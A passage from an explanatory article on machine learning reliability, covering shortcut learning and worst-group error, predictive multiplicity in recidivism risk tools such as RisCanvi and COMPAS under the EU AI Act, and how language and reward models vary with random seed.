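Among the models that fit all the training data, training tends to find one with a small norm. A toy example shows how this can favour the shortcut. Suppose 100 training examples have labels of +1 or −1. The shortcut feature equals the label in 95 of them and has the opposite sign in the other 5, which are the minority. The true feature is noisier, equalling the label in 80% of each group and having the opposite sign in the rest.

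Each example also has a private feature, which is 1 for that example and 0 for all others. It stands for the accidental details that let a large model recognise a single training image. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. This sum must have the right sign and a size of at least 1 for every example.

A model that uses the shortcut can give it a weight of 1, which takes care of the 95 majority examples. For the 5 exceptions, the shortcut pushes the output by 1 in the wrong direction, so each private feature needs a weight of size 2 to correct it. The squared length of the weights is

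1² + 5·2² = 21

A model that uses the true feature in the same way has 20 exceptions to memorise, so its squared length is

1² + 20·2² = 81

The minimum-norm solution mixes the two features, with a weight of 0.80 on the shortcut and 0.16 on the true feature, and has a squared length of about 18. New examples don't have the private features of old ones, so the model follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree. It gets every new minority example wrong, and 5% of new examples overall. A model based on the true feature would get 20% wrong in each group.

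A small model has no private features and can't memorise anything. Without extra weight on the minority examples, it would also follow the shortcut, because the shortcut is wrong for 5 examples and the true feature is wrong for 20. But if each minority example counts 19 times, the two groups have equal total weight. The shortcut is then wrong for half of the total weight and the true feature for a fifth, so the small model uses the true feature.

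The outcome depends on the size of the majority and on how informative the shortcut is compared with the true feature. With 25 exceptions to the shortcut instead of 5, the total for using the shortcut would be 1 + 25·4 = 101, more than the 81 for the true feature. If instead the true feature were wrong in only 2 examples, its total would be 1 + 2·4 = 9, less than the 21 for the shortcut.

Sagawa and colleagues ran simulations with 3,000 examples, varying the share in the majority groups and how informative the shortcut was compared with the true feature. With 90% of the examples in the majority groups and a true feature much noisier than the shortcut, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were equal in size, large models did better than all the small ones. Small models did better only when the shortcut was at least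 as informative as the true feature.

They also proved a version of the result for linear models with many noise features. The squared length of a solution that uses the shortcut grows with the number of minority examples, while that of a solution that uses the true feature grows with the size of the whole training set. A large enough model then has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a reweighted model without the noise features stays below a quarter. The theorem applies only when the majority makes up at least 99.95% of the examples, so the simulations are a better guide to how common the problem might be. Sagawa and colleagues also acknowledge that models may rely on shortcuts in real data for another reason, such as the true rule being more complicated.

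An in-distribution test won't reveal the problem, because the shortcut improves the score. In the toy example it lowers the average error from 20% to 5%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off in regression between a model's reliance on a shortcut and its test loss.

### Why extra weight fades and discarding data can help

With the classification loss e^(−score) from earlier, giving an example 62 times the weight changes its loss to

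62·e^(−score) = e^(−(score − 4.1))

because ln 62 is about 4.1. The extra weight is therefore equivalent to lowering the example's score by 4.1. This matters a great deal when scores are around 5. But once the model fits every example, the scores keep growing, so a fixed difference of 4.1 becomes negligible, and weighted and unweighted training approach the same maximum-margin solution. In the toy example, too, the model has to satisfy the same 100 conditions whatever the weights.

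*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that importance weights, in ratios of up to 256 to 1, had a clear effect on ordinary networks early in training. After enough epochs, however, most of the networks were indistinguishable from those trained without importance weights. A penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect, but dropout did not. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained the fading formally through the implicit bias of gradient descent.

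Discarding majority examples works differently because it removes some of the conditions. If the toy data set keeps only 5 majority examples and the 5 minority ones, the shortcut still has 5 exceptions, for a total of 21. The true feature now has about 2, for a total of 9, which is lower than the shortcut's.

Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA images and under 5% of Waterbirds. With the groups equal in size, larger models had lower worst-group errors. On CelebA, a large model trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small model trained with extra weight on the rare groups. Discarding 97% of the photographs raised the average error, which was only 4.6% for a large model trained on all of them without weights.

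Discarding data can help even without a shortcut. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* A maximum-margin boundary depends only on the most extreme examples, and those are more extreme in a larger sample. Suppose one class has 10,000 examples spread normally around −4 and the other has 100 around +4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The highest example of the large class will be at about −0.15 and the lowest of the small class at about 1.49. The boundary lies halfway between them, at 0.67 instead of 0, which raises the small class's error from about 3 to 43 in 100,000. Discarding 9,900 examples from the large class moves the boundary back to about 0. If the values have a sharp limit, as in a uniform distribution, the extra examples hardly move the boundary, so discarding them makes little difference. Chaudhuri and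 colleagues prove similar results for groups within classes.

### Regularisation, group-robust training and the last layer

Group-robust training, also known as group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. At each step the algorithm increases the weight of groups with a high loss. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut in MultiNLI is that contradictions often contain words such as "never". These are the worst-group test errors:

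| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard regularisation | 40.0% | 58.9% | 34.3% |
| Group-robust, standard regularisation | 23.1% | 58.9% | 33.6% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on parameters | 78.7% | 62.2% | – |
| Group-robust, strong penalty on parameters | 15.4% | 13.3% | – |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.3% | 75.0% | 34.0% |
| Group-robust, stopped early | 14.0% | 11.7% | 22.3% |

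With standard regularisation, the networks fitted nearly all the training data. No group had much loss left, so group-robust training had little to work on. Regularisation by itself made the image results worse. An ordinary network that can't fit everything gets its lowest average loss by leaving the rare group unfitted, and with the strong penalty it got only 35.7% of the worst group right even on the Waterbirds training images. The large improvements came from combining the two methods. (For MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, so only early stopping appears in the table.)

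The penalties were 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength. With early stopping, group-robust training raised the average error by one to three percentage points compared with ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues also made the algorithm fit small groups more closely, because small groups have a larger gap between training and test error. With the strong penalty, this lowered the worst-group error on Waterbirds from 15.4% to 9.5%.

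Fixed extra weights for rare groups also did fairly well once the researchers tuned the penalty and the stopping time. The worst-group error was 12.0% on Waterbirds and 16.7% on CelebA, compared with 8.6% and 11.1% for group-robust training tuned in the same way. On MultiNLI, however, extra weight did slightly worse than ordinary training. Tuning may also explain why Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues found that simply reweighting or discarding data could match more elaborate methods (*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, 2021). They report that group labels matter more for choosing among trained models than during training.

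Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to retrain only the network's last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. The network's worst-group error was 61.6% on ordinary test images but only 6% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

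They therefore kept the trained network and retrained only the last layer, on a small held-out set with equal groups.

| Data set | Worst-group error before | Worst-group error after | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.1% | 7.1% | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| CelebA | 53.1% | 11.7% | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| MultiNLI | 34.1% | 25.3% | 17.2% | 17.9% |

These networks may have learned to recognise birds during pre-training on ImageNet. But Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in small networks trained from scratch on pictures that combined an easy digit, which served as the shortcut, with a harder image. They could recover the true feature from the network in all but the most extreme case, where the digit always matched the label and the harder image was a photograph of a car or truck. Large networks that memorise exceptions can therefore also learn the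 true feature but give it too little weight, as the toy model did.

All these remedies require someone to think of the shortcut in advance and label at least some examples with it.

### When larger models help

If nobody has labelled the groups, the developer can only choose between a smaller and a larger model. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, varied the width and depth of several kinds of network and trained them without group weights. Larger models did not have higher worst-group errors. For pre-trained networks, the error fell with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, it was about 18% lower for the 152-layer ResNet than for the 18-layer one. Size made little difference on CelebA or in networks trained from scratch.

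This is compatible with the 2020 results, which also showed no clear harm from size when rare groups were given no extra weight. It does not mean that the larger models did well on rare groups. In one comparison, Pham and colleagues report a worst-group error on Waterbirds of about 60% with ordinary training and 15% with group-robust training.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, balanced the classes instead of the groups, for example by using equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, which requires no group labels. They fine-tuned pre-trained models with 3.4 to 101 million parameters. With suitable balancing, larger models generally did better on the worst-performing group, by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted their training data exactly and up to 40 among those that didn't. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger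 models did no better or did worse on that group.

The suitable way to balance the classes depends on which class contains the rare group. Discarding non-blond people helps on CelebA because all the blond men stay in the data. The same method hurts on Waterbirds, where discarding landbirds reduces the 184 landbirds on water to about 56. Giving the smaller class extra weight worked at first on CelebA and on a set of online comments, but worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the few minority examples.

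The original finding therefore holds when developers give rare groups extra weight, train to an exact fit with little regularisation, and use data in which the shortcut works for a large majority of examples and is more informative than the true feature. The Waterbirds models of 2020 showed the effect despite using pre-trained features, so pre-training alone doesn't prevent it. Fine-tuning the whole network on suitably balanced data often prevents it, though the evidence for language comes from BERT, which is small by the standards of 2026.

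Results for vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, are mixed. *From What to How* (2025) reports that larger versions of CLIP, a widely used example, were consistently better at telling real members of a class from images that only shared a shortcut with it. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 models. In comparisons where only size changed, larger models gained 2.6% in ImageNet accuracy on average but lost 4.2% in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a test with several shortcuts at once. The CLIP study scored how well a model ranks images, and the overall ranking can improve even while the model makes more wrong decisions about one rare group. The loss on UrbanCars need not come from memorising exceptions, because neither result depends on the models having fitted their training data exactly.

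Large models that answer questions about images still use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns, and even the best model often relied on them. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped with patterns the models hadn't seen before, but lowered their overall performance.

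## Equally accurate models that decide differently about people

Two models can be equally accurate overall, and even within every group, yet lead to opposite decisions about the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. It is one consequence of underspecification, but it can occur without a distribution shift, because the models can disagree about people like those in the training data. Recidivism prediction, which estimates whether someone leaving prison will commit another crime, is one of the most studied cases. The estimate can influence parole decisions, so the choice between two equally accurate models may affect how long a person stays in prison.

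### Why reoffending is hard to predict

Much of what decides whether a person reoffends happens after release, so prison records don't contain it. The labels are also unreliable. Singh and Castillo (2026) explain in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that courts are slow, so some people return to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence. That isn't recidivism, but it looks the same in a list of prison admissions. Some tools use new arrests as labels instead, but an arrest isn't a conviction, and arrest rates differ between groups.

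Even a very simple model can show the effect of this noise. Suppose a prison asks two questions about 400 people: whether they are under 25 and whether they have an earlier conviction. Rule A classifies everyone under 25 as high risk, and rule B does the same for everyone with an earlier conviction.

| Group (100 people each) | Reoffend | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, earlier conviction | 70 | High | High |
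| Under 25, no earlier conviction | 50 | High | Low |
| 25 or over, earlier conviction | 50 | Low | High |
| 25 or over, no earlier conviction | 20 | Low | Low |

Both rules are right about 70 + 50 + 50 + 80 = 250 people, or 62.5%, and no other rule using these two questions can do better. But they disagree about 200 of the 400 people. If half the people in the two middle groups really do reoffend in the long run, more data will not show that either rule is more accurate.

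### Rashomon sets, ambiguity and discrepancy

The formal definition starts from a class H of possible models. L(h) is the error of model h on a data set, and h* is the model in H with the lowest error. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = all models h in H with L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. In the example, rules A and B both belong to the Rashomon set even when ε = 0.

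In 2020, Charles Marx and colleagues introduced two measures of disagreement within a set of equally accurate models. Both compare the set with a baseline model, such as the one a developer plans to use. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that any single model in the set would change. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision at least one model in the set would change.

Suppose ten models are about as accurate as a baseline model, and each changes the baseline's decisions for a different 30 of 1,000 people. Replacing the baseline with any one of them changes 3% of decisions, so the discrepancy is 3%. But 300 people would get a different decision from one of the ten, so the ambiguity is 30%. Discrepancy is more useful to an agency that wants to know how much replacing its model could change, while ambiguity matters more to a prisoner who wants to know whether an equally good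 model would have decided differently.

When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. A model that changes 30 of the baseline's decisions therefore keeps the same accuracy if it corrects 15 errors and makes 15 new ones. If all ten models do this, each changing decisions about different people, the baseline must have made at least 150 errors. For the same reason, two models that are each right 99% of the time can disagree about at most 2% of people.

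Marx and colleagues computed both measures exactly for linear classifiers on data from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in the United States. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) reports that, with a tolerance of one percentage point of accuracy, they found a discrepancy of over 17% and an ambiguity of 44%. Small decision trees show the same problem. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to list every sparse tree in the Rashomon set for a simplified version of the COMPAS data. They found more than two million trees, with an ambiguity of 52%. Severe predictive multiplicity can therefore occur without overparametrisation.

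Conflicting predictions can also affect some groups more than others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the measures to predicted risks, with ambiguity as the share of people whose risk differs by at least a set amount between near-equal models. For predicting rearrest, the ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics. The results also depended on whether "near-equal" referred to the loss, the ranking of people by risk or the calibration. An ambiguity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance and the performance measure used.

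### A risk tool in Catalan prisons

Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It uses 43 facts about a prisoner, such as age at first offence and level of education, to estimate the risk that the prisoner will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. Prison staff consider the resulting low, medium or high rating in their evaluations, which inform court decisions on parole.

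To get reliable labels, Singh and Castillo translated the legal definition of recidivism into an algorithm. Researchers at the Catalan justice department checked samples of its output and explained its mistakes, and the two groups repeated this until the labels matched. The resulting data set covers 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's own training data. About 39% of the releases ended in recidivism.

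Their models are points systems with whole-number weights, and a person whose total reaches a threshold counts as a likely reoffender. No weight may be negative, so progress in rehabilitation can never raise a score. They trained these models on people released before 2019 and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. For comparison, they tested RisCanvi and CatBoost, a more complex method that combines many decision trees.

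| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders rated high risk | Reoffenders rated low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Points systems | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |

RisCanvi's accuracy is misleading because only 29% of the test group reoffended, so labelling everyone low risk would have been right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracy for reoffenders and the accuracy for non-reoffenders.

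Singh and Castillo then searched for many points systems within one percentage point of the best training error they had found, and kept the 78 with small differences in error rates between groups. The weights of these systems differed considerably, but two drawn at random gave the same answer for 91% of the test group on average.

Equal accuracy alone would have allowed much less agreement. If K models each have an error rate e, the average disagreement between two of them can be as high as about

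2·e·(1 − e)·K/(K − 1)

which happens when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. For 78 models with an error rate of 35.4%, the average for the points systems above, this is 46%, so agreement could have been as low as 54%. The models agreed more because they mostly made the same mistakes.

Singh and Castillo conclude that predictive multiplicity was limited. That fairly describes the 91%, but all 78 models agreed on only about 70% of the test group. For the other 30%, some 560 people, the decision depended on which model the prison used. The 78 models are only a sample of the Rashomon set, so a fuller search could find more such people. The COMPAS figures are higher, but the studies used different labels, model classes and tolerances, so the gap doesn't show that Catalan prisoners are easier to predict.

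### Noise, small samples, flexible models and chance

A large Rashomon set can have several causes, which call for different responses. Noise in the outcomes is the hardest to remove. It was the only cause in the example with two questions, where only a more informative question could have reduced the disagreement. Lesia Semenova and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding noise to a data set tends to enlarge the Rashomon set.

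Small samples add a separate kind of uncertainty. Suppose the two middle groups really reoffend at rates of 53% and 47%. With 100 people in each group, the groups would appear in the wrong order in the sample about one time in five, and the developer would choose the worse rule. With 10,000 in each, this would almost never happen.

Frohnapfel and colleagues demonstrated the effect with artificial data in which half of the cases had random labels. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 examples, varying only the settings and the random seed. The trees made similar predictions even where the labels were random. When the researchers instead trained 200 trees, each on a different random draw from the 8,000 examples, the trees disagreed about most of the random cases, as they should. Retraining on the same data can therefore greatly understate how much a decision depends on who happened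 to be in the sample.

A more flexible model class usually contains more models that score nearly the same, and restricting the class usually leaves fewer. Singh and Castillo suggest that their ban on negative weights and their fairness requirement may have helped keep disagreement low, but they didn't test this separately.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, isolated the effect of chance in training. They kept the training data fixed and trained three pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting parameters in one, the order of the data in another, and the units that dropout switched off in the third. In a fourth pool, they varied all three. They did this for three tabular and two image data sets, and defined the Rashomon set as the networks whose test accuracy was within a small margin of the best in their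 pool.

On the tabular data, varying the starting parameters generally produced smaller Rashomon sets but more ambiguity than varying the order of the data or dropout. Adding models to a set cannot lower its ambiguity, so the smaller sets must have contained networks that differed more from one another. The size of a Rashomon set is therefore a poor guide to how many people its models would treat differently.

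The effects of the different sources of chance varied less on images. Ambiguity reached about 50% for CIFAR-10 and stayed below 20% for Fashion-MNIST. None of the data sets concerned decisions about people, so we can't tell from these figures how much chance in training contributes to disagreement about recidivism. Its contribution may be quite different for points systems, because a random seed affects only the search for good whole-number weights.

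### Whether the choice is arbitrary

A prisoner whom one model rates high risk could object that an equally accurate model would have rated him low risk. The test scores give no reason to prefer the first model. Frohnapfel and colleagues go further and argue that if good models disagree about a person, none of them can make a meaningful decision about that person.

One reply is that any rule needs a cutoff. A voting age of 18 separates people born a day apart, and few people think it illegitimate just because another age would have worked as well. A fixed model also treats people with identical records identically. The Catalan results partly support this reply, because the models disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

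But the reply covers only disagreements about where the line should be, whereas rules A and B differ over which facts should count. A prison could defend rule B by arguing that people choose to commit crimes but don't choose their age. That reason isn't statistical, and the prison would have to state it openly.

The comparison with a voting age also assumes that someone fixed the rule before knowing whom it would affect. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) describes how a developer could try many defensible settings and keep the model that gives the answer they want about particular people. The model would have been trained normally and could pass an audit of its overall performance. The charge of arbitrariness seems strongest in this case, but developers could answer much of it by using published criteria to choose the model before they look at individual cases.

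### Choosing a fairer or simpler model

The same freedom lets a developer improve a model in other respects without giving up accuracy. Suppose most of the people under 25 in the two-question example are foreigners. Rule B would then classify fewer foreigners as high risk than rule A, with the same overall accuracy. In discrimination law, a model that serves the same purpose with less harm to a protected group is called a "less discriminatory alternative". Some legal scholars argue that firms should have to search for one.

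Singh and Castillo ran such a search, looking for points systems that minimised the largest difference in error rates between any two groups defined by age, sex and nationality, while raising the overall training error by at most one percentage point. On the test data, the best model's largest difference was about five percentage points. The benefit came mainly from using points systems, because their largest difference was about six percentage points even without the fairness search, compared with 11.4 for CatBoost.

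The simpler points systems were also nearly as accurate as CatBoost, with a balanced accuracy of 70.0% against 70.7%, and a prisoner or lawyer can check a points total by hand. An external audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, and these results weaken the case for doing so.

A fairness requirement excludes some models, which may reduce disagreement among those that remain. However, Cavus cites research in which requiring fairness between groups made decisions about individuals more arbitrary.

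### Making the models agree

A developer can average the predictions of many models, but explaining a decision then means explaining all the models. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) also point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that two small ensembles from the same training procedure can still disagree about people near the decision threshold.

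Reconciliation edits the models' predictions until they agree. If two models give very different risks for the same group, at least one must be wrong about that group on average, and held-out data can show which. Suppose model 1 predicts a risk of 70% for a group and model 2 predicts 40%, while 50% of the group reoffended. Model 1 is further from the observed rate, so the method in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) moves its prediction towards both that rate and the models' original average, here 55%. If both are weighted equally, the prediction becomes 52.5%. Model 2 is now further from the observed rate, and the same correction moves its prediction to 52.5% as well.

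Haghighat and colleagues tested reconciliation on 25 models of five kinds trained on COMPAS data. Afterwards, pairs of models differed by more than five percentage points in predicted risk 99.77% less often. Accuracy fell by 0.73% compared with averaging the models, but rose by between 0.28% and 2.58% on three other data sets, which concerned income, moving house and travel time.

The models now agree, but the people are no easier to predict. In the example, both models estimate the group's risk of reoffending at just above the 50% threshold, although half of its members won't reoffend. A slightly different held-out sample could have put both estimates below the threshold and changed the decision for the whole group.

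Haghighat and colleagues also tried flipping the training labels of "outliers", people whose outcomes the models confidently got wrong, and then retraining. Combined with reconciliation, this raised accuracy on COMPAS by 0.26% but reduced disagreement by only 57%. Flipping labels is also hard to justify for recidivism, because someone with a low predicted risk may really have reoffended.

Calibration, which adjusts predicted risks to match observed frequencies, can increase disagreement between models. Cavus tested three calibration methods on nine credit-risk data sets. The methods made models more consistent when the original risks were systematically too high or too low. When the risks were already accurate, calibration could fit noise in the held-out data and move people near the threshold to the other side. Calibration error and disagreement then both increased.

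### Sending contested cases to people

The model can also leave contested cases to a human expert. Banerjee and colleagues propose a consistency audit that scores each case. The score combines how far an ensemble's average prediction is from the threshold with how much each model's prediction varies under small changes to its internal representation of the input. Cases with low scores go to an expert.

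The audit can fail by missing a wrong prediction (audit risk) or by sending the expert a case the model had right (audit cost). In tests on language tasks and tabular data, auditing an ensemble missed substantially fewer errors than auditing a single model, but sent moderately more cases to experts.

A consistency audit can't detect errors that all the models share. For example, rules A and B both classify the 100 people under 25 with an earlier conviction as high risk, but 30 of them don't reoffend. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that the expert is always right, which is doubtful for recidivism because Singh and Castillo cite evidence that both laypeople and experts tend to overestimate the risk. In Catalonia, abstaining whenever the 78 models disagreed would have required about 560 extra human decisions in a group of 1,881.

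Singh and Castillo instead propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns, citing the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. In the test, this policy had a balanced accuracy of 70.6%. Compared with a typical points system, it would have rated about 200 fewer non-reoffenders as high risk, but about 77 more reoffenders as low risk.

Part of the policy's success may come from an imbalance in the training data. To count as a non-reoffender, a person had to stay out of prison for five years, so the most recent training cases were all reoffenders. Reoffenders therefore made up about 55% of the training data, compared with 29% of the test group, and this probably made the models predict reoffending too often. Raising the threshold of a single model might also have corrected some of that. The policy also becomes more lenient with every model added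 to the pool, so someone has to decide how many to include.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act classifies recidivism risk assessment as a high-risk use. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but does not specify a number or a measure. Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider, the organisation that develops the system, to document its accuracy for the authorities. Article 13 requires the provider to tell deployers, the organisations that use the system, how well it performs.

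None of these provisions mentions predictive multiplicity. Frohnapfel and colleagues base their case on Annex IV, which requires the degrees of accuracy "for specific persons". They argue that a provider must therefore report on individuals as well as on whole data sets, and that disagreement between good models is a suitable measure. But their quotation omits the rest of the phrase, "or groups of persons", so a provider could plausibly claim to comply by reporting accuracy for groups defined by age, sex or nationality. Article 13 also requires this information only "when appropriate".

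Frohnapfel and colleagues propose giving deployers a conflict ratio for every person the system assesses. The ratio is the share of similarly accurate models on the losing side of a vote, so it runs from 0 when all models agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. In the earlier example with 1,000 people, one of eleven models (the baseline and its ten competitors) disagrees with the rest about each of the 300 contested people, which gives a ratio of 0.09. Ordinary ambiguity would still be 30% if the models had split almost evenly on these people. They therefore also propose δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level δ. In the example, δ-ambiguity is zero when δ = 0.1.

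Deployers would then involve a human in the high-conflict cases instead of relying on the system alone. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond what the Act currently requires of deployers. People can also keep using a score after a human reviewer has changed it. Singh and Castillo cite reports that Catalan prosecutors opposed parole by quoting high RisCanvi scores, even though prison staff had already lowered them and explained why.

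The European standards that will turn "appropriate accuracy" into specific tests were still unfinished when Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote. The researchers expected the duties for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). This leaves time to include individual-level reporting in the standards.

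Such a standard would need to specify how providers must build their set of models. On the COMPAS data, 500 trees trained with varied data and settings gave an ambiguity of 48%, close to the 52% for the full set of two million, so building the set need not take much computing. But a provider who retrained only on identical data could report low conflict ratios for people about whom equally accurate models often disagree.

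## Language and reward models that differ only in random seed

Developers usually pre-train a large language model only once, because a second run would cost as much as the first, so they rarely find out which of its behaviours come from the data and which from the random seed. The five copies of BERT in the earlier experiments had clearly different gender associations, but BERT learns by filling in missing words, whereas the models behind most assistants predict the next token. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the pre-training of next-token models at five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters.

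### Fifty pre-training runs

The researchers added nine seeds per size to an existing family of models called Pythia, for a total of fifty runs. The seed determined the starting parameters and how documents were shuffled into batches. Every run used about 300 billion tokens, or 730 per parameter at the largest size and 21,000 at the smallest. None of the models was therefore overparametrised by the usual comparison of parameters with training data.

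Within each size, most seeds had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Their individual answers were much less alike. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, runs that differed only in seed had a κ of about 0.5. If answers are spread evenly over four options, chance agreement is 25%, and two runs would give the same answer on about 62.5% of the questions, since (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.5. They would disagree on the rest, more than a third, despite their similar scores. These small models make many mistakes, so more accurate models would probably disagree less.

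Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in training loss, which no other run had, and their final accuracy was unusual for their size. Statistics of the parameters began to look abnormal well before accuracy fell. But these statistics predicted final accuracy reliably only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much by stopping a bad run. A developer can see a loss spike, but differences between the answers of the other eight runs of that size are harder to detect because they don't show up in the loss or the accuracy.

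Scores on gender-bias benchmarks varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models' real biases differ less than their scores do, and that the benchmarks are unreliable because they are small and contain poor questions. Their explanation is plausible, and Jordan's method of splitting a test in half could check part of it.

### Runs that drift apart while they improve

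Two runs can choose the same answer with very different probabilities. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) therefore compared the full list of probabilities that each run gives for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose only two words are possible. Run A gives "river" a probability of 0.8 and "road" 0.2, while run B gives each word 0.5. The divergence of B from A is the average log ratio of their probabilities, weighted by A's:

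0.8·ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

It is zero if the two runs agree exactly, and becomes very large if B gives almost no probability to a word that A makes likely.

Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size and averaged the divergence over 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They found four phases.

| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models predict |
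|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is, whatever came before |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Tokens that suit the context |
| From 2,000 | Falls slowly, except in the smallest models | Tokens that suit a longer context |

The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the runs became less alike while each got better at predicting text. Suppose two runs have learned only that "river" and "road" are equally common, and give each word a probability of 0.5 after any text. Run A then learns that "river" tends to follow "the boat crossed the", and run B learns that "road" tends to follow "the lorry left the". Both now have a lower loss, but they disagree in two contexts where they used to agree.

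In the fourth phase, larger models with different seeds converged again faster than smaller ones. The smallest models disagreed about as much at the end of training as at the start. All sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the models with the most parameters per token agreed most, and spare parameters can't be the main source of the disagreement. Models that matched the true probabilities perfectly would agree with each other. The disagreement more likely arises because a small model can't learn every pattern in the text, and models with different seeds miss different ones.

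One of the five 410-million-parameter runs had a loss spike. That run is in four of the ten possible pairs and probably makes the largest models look less alike than they usually are.

By the end of training, the runs made similar predictions for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the" and "of". Their predictions for nouns, verbs and adjectives varied more between seeds, and their predictions for rare tokens differed more after training than before it.

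In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) found that 410-million-parameter models differing only in seed were about 0.1 bits per byte of text apart, excluding the two runs with loss spikes. Pythia models of different sizes differed by 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte. Fine-tuning typically changed a model by 0.40 bits per byte, and storing its parameters in 8 bits changed it by 0.44. The seed therefore affects the average prediction less than several routine decisions that developers make after pre-training.

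The trend with size is encouraging, but 410 million parameters is tiny by 2026 standards, and results from five small sizes can't show how two runs of a current model would compare. The test text also came from the same collection as the training text, so a small divergence on it doesn't rule out different responses to other kinds of prompt. The runs agreed least on rare tokens, where data were scarcest, which makes such differences more plausible, although a rare word in ordinary text is not a distribution shift.

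### Reward models with the same accuracy

To turn a language model into an assistant, developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to score its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training fits the scores r1 and r2 to their choices through the formula

probability that people prefer answer 2 = 1/(1 + e^(−(r2 − r1)))

For instance, if answer 2 scores one point higher than answer 1, the predicted probability is 73%. The developers then train the assistant to give answers with high scores.

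Because only the difference between two scores matters, adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes neither the predictions nor the ranking, so it is harmless in a single reward model. But such shifts would make the scores of several reward models hard to combine. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) removed them with a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

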